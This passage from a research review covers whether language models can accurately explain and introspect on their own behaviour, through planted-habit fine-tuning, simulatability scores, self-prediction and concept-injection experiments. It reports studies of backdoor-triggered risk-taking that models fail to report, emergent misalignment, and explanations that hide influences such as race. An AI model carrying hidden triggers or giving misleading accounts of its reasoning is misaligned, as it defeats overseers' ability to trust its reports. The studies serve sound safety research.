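Task accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations for chess and Hot Square Capture didn't improve. The models invented rules, such as that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. They explained sorting better, though one explanation described ordering the numbers alphabetically. Sorting is easy to explain without any self-knowledge, since a model can read the sorted list and ascending order is the obvious guess.

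The researchers tried a version of the table task that used addition instead of subtraction. After training, the model often stated the rule correctly, but they later found that it had done so about as often before training. The rule was an obvious guess, so the model's correct answers were misleading evidence of success.

The subtraction task is the best designed of the four. The researchers generated new tables for every example and tested the models on unfamiliar ones, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising answers and almost certainly had to compute the difference. Hot Square Capture is less conclusive because it has only 480 positions, and 86% of them are draws with perfect play. A model might learn good moves without representing the capture rule, and then it would have no rule to report.

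Neither model could state the rules of Hot Square Capture, even when allowed to reason in writing before each move. Both learned to play well through trial and error, but their reasoning was incoherent or illegible. Throughout training, gpt-oss-20b answered that it didn't know the rules.

### Habits that models can describe

Betley and colleagues (2025) had found more encouraging results for habits in *Tell Me About Yourself*. According to Lindsey, they fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions and then asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" The models answered "Risk-seeking", although the training examples showed which options to pick without labeling any as risky. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure".

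Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open-weight models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). After training on risky choices, Gemma-2-9B described itself as risk-seeking in 100% of responses. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reported writing insecure code in 82 to 85% of responses. Gemma-2-27B, trained on a game in which the model manipulates a user into saying a target word such as "ring", identified its target in 56 to 72% of responses, depending on the word and the training method.

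Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the models answered before training, a baseline that the addition task showed to be essential, but another of their experiments provides a rough substitute. They extracted the change that insecure-code training had made to a model's activations, applied it to a model without that training, and asked that model about risk. Only 10 to 11% of its answers were risk-seeking. When they applied the change from risk training and asked about code, the model reported insecure code in 18 to 22% of its answers. So training on the habit itself seems to account for most of the higher rates.

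Some models' self-descriptions also change when their habits change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that contains only wrong answers to trivia questions but is known to make models behave harmfully in general. The trained model rated itself as significantly more harmful than the original model rated itself. Its ratings fell again after further training reversed the harmful behaviour.

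Researchers had planted all of these habits, and models seem much worse at describing habits they picked up in ordinary training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured behaviours such as giving in when a user pushes back, and asked models to predict how often they would do so. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Showing the models the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28.

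### Why planted habits are easier to describe than procedures

Risk-seeking is a familiar trait with a name, while subtracting the numbers for two Greek letters is an arbitrary procedure. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows how this difference could matter. Training Gemma 3 12B to prefer risky or safe options had much the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's activations. In the version trained to be safe, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Training had apparently strengthened a concept the model already had, and that concept affected both its choices and its self-description. The model may have no such concept for an arbitrary procedure.

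The same study contains the best-controlled comparison, because it used one model for several tasks. When training could change all of the model's layers, the model could describe its attitude to risk, but it could not define a mathematical function it had learned from examples, or identify a city it had learned about only through distances and directions to other places. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly but failed to report having a trigger, although Betley and colleagues had found that models could report one.

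Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since models can describe some things that are not traits. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could partly report random attribute weights. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions under meaningless names from only their inputs and outputs. It could then write definitions for many of them, such as dividing by three and rounding down. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers checked how often it gave the same definition when asked about a different function. A model that always answered with one of the 19 definitions would score about 5% on this check, and GPT-3.5 did substantially better when asked about the right function. However, it failed on some functions, and those it defined are simpler than a procedure with two lookups and a subtraction.

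The forum researchers suspect that their training was too narrow. For instance, a model that had learned to sort lists did noticeably worse when asked to insert a number into a sorted list. The training in *Connecting the Dots* was more varied and included adding and combining functions. But training only on choices between risky and safe options is also narrow, and it produces accurate self-descriptions.

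Where training changes the network may matter more than how varied the examples are. Wang and colleagues' model could define the function 3x + 2 when they trained only a single early layer, but not when they trained every layer. Similarly, Atkinson and colleagues found that models reported their preferences more accurately when training changed only the earlier layers. Sherburn and colleagues had proposed a related, untested explanation for GPT-3's failure. They suggested that fine-tuning might just have attached a classifier to the end of the network, which the model would be unable to describe.

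Model size only partly explains how well models describe what they have learned. Gemma-2-9B, which described its risk-seeking perfectly, is about as large as the Llama model that couldn't explain Hot Square Capture. Size probably matters more when the rule or habit is complicated. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both.

The questions also differed in difficulty. Bozoukov and colleagues asked for a one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", so even a small effect of the training could change the answer. The forum researchers asked for a full description of a procedure. In ArticulateRules, GPT-3 was trained on correct answers and then picked the right rule from two options 79% of the time, averaged over ten rules, but wrote it correctly only 6% of the time. Guessing accounts for some of that difference, but not most of it. Asking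 the forum study's models before and after training whether they add or subtract the two numbers would show whether they can recognize more of the procedure than they can describe.

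## Whether an explanation helps others predict the model

The tests so far compare a model's statement with a driver that researchers have planted, varied or estimated. Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to similar cases, a property called *simulatability*. If the explanation states the criteria the model applied, people who have read it should predict those answers better than people who have seen only the original answer. For example, if a model rejects a job applicant and explains that it ignores gender, a reader will expect it to reject an otherwise identical applicant of another gender. If the model accepts that applicant, the explanation has misled the reader.

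### From precision to gain

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, first applied this test to free-text explanations of related inputs. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested hints.) In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. From that explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

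Language models wrote follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. *Simulation precision* is how often the model's actual answer matched the implied one, counting only questions where the explanation implied an answer. On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does detect bad explanations.

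Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012), although the raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the explanations more accurate.

But a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped. A reader who knew only that GPT-4 thought BLTs were hard to find might have made the same prediction about pork belly. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the reader predict twice, without the explanation and then with it, and calculate the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

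**NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)**

If accuracy is 70% without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30:

**NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%**

An NSG of 100% means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made predictions less accurate overall. NSG is a net figure, so an NSG of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of explanations are faithful. The explanations might have corrected 15 predictions in 100 and made 6 correct ones wrong. NSG also depends on accuracy without the explanations, so the same 9-point gain would give an NSG of 60% if that accuracy were 85% rather than 70%.

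### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets. Six contain records about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The model uses these to predict whether a person has heart disease or diabetes, will have a recurrence of breast cancer, will leave an employer, earns over $50,000, or accepted a bank's offer. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

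Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases, for 7,000 in total. The tested model answered the first case and explained its answer, and separately answered the second. Five language models, four of them also among the 18 tested, served as *predictors*. They saw the first case and the tested model's answer to it, and predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without the explanation.

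Explanations improved predictions on average for all 18 models, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows ten of the models, and its last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
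|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
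| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models' explanations scored lowest, but above a modest size, scores showed no clear trend with model size. Gemma 3 4B scored higher than every Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini model tested. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer raised its score slightly, while doing the same for GPT-5.2 made no detectable difference.

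An NSG also depends on how strong the chosen predictors are. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from the explanations, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were more accurate to begin with, gained about 5. The stronger two also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, roughly 23% compared with 33 to 36% for the weaker three.

NSG varied more between datasets than between most models. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for Moral Machines, where all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there.

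Diabetes predictions may be easy to explain because one familiar factor can determine the answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on three smaller reasoning models, using their chains of thought as the explanations. One of them, Olmo 3 7B, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. Glucose was the stated deciding factor in its reasoning, and its NSG on this dataset was 76.7%.

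### When every predictor is wrong

The trolley-style dilemma described at the start, in which GPT-5.2 broke its stated principle of inaction, is one of the highly misleading cases.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000 in 1994. Its long explanation called her occupation the most critical factor and discussed the gender pay gap, but didn't mention race or marital status. It predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, so race, marital status or both probably affected the answer.

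The highly misleading rate may overstate the harm from explanations, because it counts every case in which all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation, even if they would also have been wrong without it. Because the tested model answered each question only once, the rate also includes cases where the model happened to give an answer it usually wouldn't.

For each feature, Mayne and colleagues divided the highly misleading rate among pairs where the feature changed by the rate among pairs where it didn't. For breast cancer, the ratio was 1.83 for radiation therapy but about 1 for the degree of malignancy, which influenced the answers most. For income, the ratios were above 1 for education and occupation but close to 1 for race, sex and age. The researchers conclude that the models mostly failed because they had difficulty articulating relevant factors, not because they were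 trying to hide social bias. But a ratio close to 1 for race means only that the highly misleading rate was about the same whether or not race changed, so the explanations could still have been inaccurate about race.

### The limit set by inconsistent answers

If a model answers "yes" to a question in 60% of runs, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation. To estimate this limit, Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question many times and calculated the NSG of a predictor that always gave the model's most common answer. That predictor would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistent answers explain less than half of the gap between these scores and 100%.

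Inconsistent answers can make a model's explanations much less useful for predicting its behavior. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B to reason in fewer words, the share of its diabetes answers that matched its most common answer to the same question fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its NSG on that dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model still described glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

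A model could in principle report its own inconsistency. GPT-5.2 once wrote that it had picked one side of a dilemma arbitrarily, only because it had to choose. That may well have been true, but a model can't get credit for such a report on a test that collects only one answer per question.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help others predict a model simply because it contains sensible reasoning about the task. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the first case. They used the three best models from each family.

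| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. In one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted at first that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she was new, while Claude stressed that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. When the second case gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Claude didn't. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had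 the other model's.

That example is unusually clear. In the table, another model's explanation provides about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what predictors learn is reasoning that capable models share. Only the remainder is evidence of privileged access, and even that may have a simpler source than introspection. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in a summary of their work that models may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

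Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in questions about short passages. Llama 3 8B's chain of thought made predictions of that model's own answers 24.0 points more accurate, and predictions of two other models' answers 18.2 points more accurate on average.

### People as predictors

The argument for simulatability is about what users learn, but the predictors in these experiments are mostly language models. An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), tested both people and language models as predictors. Hong and Roth took yes-or-no questions from the same source as Chen and colleagues and created follow-up questions in seven ways. The predictors saw a model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the follow-up, first without the model's explanation and then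 with it.

Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points when a weaker language model made the predictions, and by about 15 when a stronger one did. Some of this gain may not reflect better predictions. Without explanations, the weaker predictor scored 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers also recorded how often predictors guessed at all, so the low score probably counts unanswered questions as wrong. If so, an explanation could raise accuracy merely by encouraging predictors to guess.

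The 28 human participants gained far less. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants used the explanation well by applying its stated criterion to the follow-up question. Others relied on a detail that did not matter. One switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reasoning that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police work dangerous.

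This was a small study of an old model, and better explanations might help people more. But its results are a reason not to assume that an NSG measured with language models applies to human readers. An explanation that makes users much more confident but hardly more accurate could be worse than no explanation.

### How the choice of counterfactuals can spoil the result

Every such score depends on which follow-up questions the researchers choose. In Hong and Roth's study, people who saw no explanations predicted 82% of the model's answers correctly when the follow-up changed a quantity, such as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" They predicted only 36% correctly when it reversed an assumption, such as by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Explanations changed accuracy by anywhere from −2 to +6 points.

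A second case that is too remote from the first doesn't test the explanation, because predicting the model's answer depends on information the explanation couldn't be expected to include. For example, one model answered that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explained this by comparing their weights. The follow-up question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

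Automatic editing can also produce impossible cases. Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method, which changes one concept at a time, to the breast cancer records. One edited record described a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model might respond to the contradiction, and no explanation of the original case would help predict that response.

When the second case is written to suit the explanation, the test can miss important factors that the explanation omits. Chen and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the explanation implied, which was 53 to 59% of those written for the yes-or-no task. An explanation might imply no answer when an omitted factor changed, so those questions wouldn't count against it. The researchers measured the variety of the remaining questions separately and found no correlation with precision.

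Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by drawing both cases from real records that differ in at most two features. For Moral Machines, which has no such records, they generated the scenarios and varied the number of each kind of person. The choice of limit can still affect NSG, which fell for Qwen 3 32B as they raised the limit from one to three to five.

Even with good counterfactuals, a predictor may not use the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, mostly using explanations produced by other techniques. For a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation listed words like "teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another listed words like "professor" as evidence against it. Both led to the same accuracy, 71.2%, apparently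 because the predictors mostly classified the biographies themselves. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the classifier gets wrong. The problem is less likely in the data Mayne and colleagues used, where the tested models' answers were correct only 39 to 67% of the time on average. But a predictor can still do well without the explanation if it makes the same mistakes as the tested model.

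### Why the verdict is kinder than with planted cues

In planted-cue studies, models often leave out what changed their answers, while Mayne and colleagues call their findings "a positive case" for self-explanations. The two kinds of study measure different things. An articulation rate covers only outputs that a factor changed, and an explanation that omits this factor gets no credit for its accurate parts. NSG averages over all pairs, including those where the answer stays the same, and an explanation that names the main factor can score well even if it omits a lesser one.

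The results for one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, show how much this could matter. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, this predictor wrongly expected a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 66.9% to 77.8%. Suppose that the answer changed in 20 of every 100 pairs. The correct predictions would then divide up like this:

| | Pairs | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
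|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stayed the same | 80 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| Answer changed | 20 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| All | 100 | 66.9 | 77.8 |

Although the NSG is a respectable 33%, the explanations made the predictor worse at recognising when the answer would change. The figure of 20 is assumed, but the conclusion holds for any number below about 37.

In their smaller models, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that seeing the chain of thought lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points when the second case changed the model's answer, although a predictor that knew the model's usual answers would have gained 6 to 10 points. One possible reason is that an explanation gives reasons for the answer without showing how small a change would have reversed it, which makes the answer seem more secure than it is. Cases where the answer changes are the ones that reveal what drives it, and on those cases the results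 are no more favorable to explanations than the results of the cue studies.

The two designs also elicit explanations differently. In cue studies, researchers usually search a chain of thought for an influence that the model was never asked about. Mayne and colleagues asked models for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors. Outside Moral Machines, their cases were described by at most 13 features. In the Qwen 3 models, the requested explanations gave a higher NSG than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

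The test by Mayne and colleagues also involves different factors from hint-based tests. A patient's glucose level is an acceptable basis for a diagnosis, and there is no obvious reason for a model to omit it. On questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, NSG was only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models on the main datasets. However, the test doesn't require a model to follow a hint, so it can still be used on models that ignore hints.

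## Whether accurate reports come from self-knowledge or from guessing

A model can correctly report what drove its answer without any special knowledge of itself. In the table-lookup task, one model often stated the addition rule it had learned, but it had guessed that rule about as often before the training. Researchers therefore test for *privileged access*, knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you know about without watching your own behaviour but other people have to infer from what you say and do.

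### Ways to be right without looking inward

Each way of being right for the wrong reason needs its own control.

| How the model could get the report right | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense about the task | Naming efficacy as the reason for choosing a drug | Give the model random preferences, and put the same question to a copy without that training |
| Reading its own earlier answers | Inferring a taste for large condos from the condos it has just picked | Ask for the report in a fresh context |
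| Facts that anyone could learn from its behaviour | Predicting that it will give in to "Are you sure?" because it usually does | Train another model on the same record of behaviour, and compare the two |
| Simulating its own answer | Working out the answer internally, then describing it | Ask what influenced the answer, not what the answer would be |
| A self-description stored in training | Learning "I am risk-seeking" along with the risky choices | Change the model's behaviour or internal state afterwards, and check whether the report changes too |

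Plunkett and colleagues used random preferences, fresh contexts and untrained models, but the model's accurate reports could still come from a stored self-description. Comparing the model with an untrained copy can't rule this out, because the copy has neither the preference nor the description.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's simulation of its own answer counts as introspection. Suppose someone asks a model whether its answer to a sum would be even or odd. The model could compute the answer without writing it down, then check whether it is even. No other model can do this for it, so the model has privileged access to its answer, but the simulation shows only what it would answer, not why. To find out whether a factor drives its answer, the model would have to simulate the answer with and without that factor and compare the results.

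### Models that predict themselves and each other

Most later work on privileged access builds on a test from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Models had to predict a property of their answer to a prompt without writing out the answer or any chain of thought. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its response would be "u".

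Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common reply would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model relied only on its training examples to predict itself, the second should predict it equally well.

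Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

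The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were, although the training examples didn't include probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" in 70% of its answers, but the training examples would give only "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3.

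After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of predictions. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Predictions based only on stored facts about the model would have kept matching the old behaviour, so such facts can't explain the whole result.

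These results concern what a model will answer, and they don't carry over well to what drives the answer. After being trained to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, Llama was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama had learned something true about its own susceptibility, but GPT-4o could learn it just as well from examples.

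*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same for a wider range of counterfactuals. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Both models became much better at judging claims about themselves, but each was equally good at judging claims about the other after training on those. The evidence on hints is mixed, however, because Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model's own explanations also helped others predict its behaviour slightly more than another model's explanations did.

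Simulation could account for this pattern. A model can plausibly compute one short answer internally and pick out its second letter, but it can't do this for a long text. Binder and colleagues' models did no better than the guessing baseline when they predicted the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Predicting the effect of a hint would require simulating two answers and comparing them, which may also be too much to do without writing out intermediate steps.

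### The problem of similar models

A model may predict its own behavior better than another model does because the two models differ, even if neither has access to its own states. Llama might learn facts about Llama more easily because it has the same training data and tendencies as the model it is learning about. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and designed a test that accounts for similarity between models.

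They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. Researchers can read a model's own preference between the two directly from the probabilities it assigns:

**direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)**

If a model is eight times as likely to produce the first of two sentences as the second, its direct preference for the first is ln 8 = 2.1. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured answering "1" over "2". They averaged the results over both orders so that a habit of answering "1" would cancel out. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a similar model's.

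A test of 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters found no evidence that their stated preferences came from self-knowledge. The correlation between stated preferences and those measured directly from probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's stated preferences correlated only about 0.03 less with an unrelated model's probabilities than with its own, and similarity between models explained that difference. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, had the same result, even for random strings of words, where no choice is correct and general knowledge of English is little help.

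The models answered most of the questions correctly, so they understood them. They seem to have judged grammar from what they had learned about it, which is separate from the probabilities they use to generate text.

The test is weakest for the most similar pairs, which were copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Their probabilities were so alike that a report that fitted one copy would also fit the other, so privileged access would hardly show. An advantage would be easier to detect in the comparison with less similar models, but none appeared there.

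Song and colleagues tested models without any special training, and Binder and colleagues had also found that such models predict themselves poorly. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, though they disagree about what training adds. The experiment in which GPT-4o's predictions changed to match its new behaviour supports Binder and colleagues, but nobody has repeated their main comparison with a near-identical second model.

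Comșa and Shanahan had accepted a model's correct inference of its own sampling temperature as minimal introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) challenged this example with a similar check, comparing models' judgments of their own temperature with other models' judgments of it. The models were no better at judging their own temperature, and neither kind of judgment beat chance. A model that gets its temperature right may just be recognising that the text looks random, which any reader could do.

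Sometimes the prompt alone contains the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined a study in which a prompt contradicts what a model knows, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to rate, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal state leaned towards the fact it had learned. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later layers, was right 50%. The researchers think the classifier may have picked up something as simple as how common the names are.

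### Adding one way and describing another

Researchers can study a model's internal processing and compare it with the model's account of how it reached an answer. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other calculates its last digit exactly. The model combines the results to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

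Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the many human-written explanations in its training data. Nobody had written down how a neural network should add, so it had to develop its own method. Its explanation describes how people usually add, which is wrong here because the model adds differently.

The same research also found accurate accounts. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, its activations contained the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

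Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding the two addition processes, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. Researchers also need a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents case studies from one model. These case studies can't show how often explanations go wrong.

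### Concepts inserted into a model's activations

Lindsey tested whether a model has access to its internal states by creating a state that the prompt doesn't reveal. To find the activation pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a different prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

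To pass, a model had to report an injection and name the right concept, both before the concept had appeared in its text. If the concept had already appeared, the model could have inferred it by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, because an inserted pattern might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by inserting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. In one odd failure, with "ocean" inserted, the model answered that it detected nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

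Two later studies repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma 3 27B, including versions from before and after it was trained to be an assistant.

| Model | Reports an insertion | Also names the concept | False alarms |
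|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

The rates aren't comparable between studies because the studies used different layers and strengths. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain because there were few control trials. A model that made false reports 9% of the time could still produce none in 30 trials. But the last two rows show why both rates are necessary. Before assistant training, Gemma reported insertions about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports carried no information. The assistant version with its refusals weakened also gave some false alarms, but it reported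 real insertions far more often. This suggests that assistant training teaches models to deny internal states they could report.

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it produced an output. He put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations just before the word, the model was more likely to say it had meant it. So the model's account depended partly on its earlier internal states, not only on the text. The account could still be wrong, since the model sometimes claimed to have meant a word that Lindsey had written.

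### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen reported an insertion but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in about 75% of cases, whatever the researchers had inserted. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models had partial access to the inserted concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "flour" is to "bread".

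They attribute the correct guesses to the inserted pattern making the model more likely to write the matching word, as it would in any text. As evidence, they found that starting the conversation with the concept word raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4, and naming gained more than detection at every layer they tested. The result resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has affected them and then supply a plausible cause.

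Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. At one layer and strength, Qwen also answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real insertions more often at the same setting, so a general tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the effect.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* added a condition in which the researchers changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Three open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test couldn't reliably distinguish this from a change to their activations, even when "textual manipulation" was an option. Llama 3.1 70B mostly reported a change to its activations, and Qwen3-32B mostly reported no manipulation. The researchers conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity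 to anything irregular.

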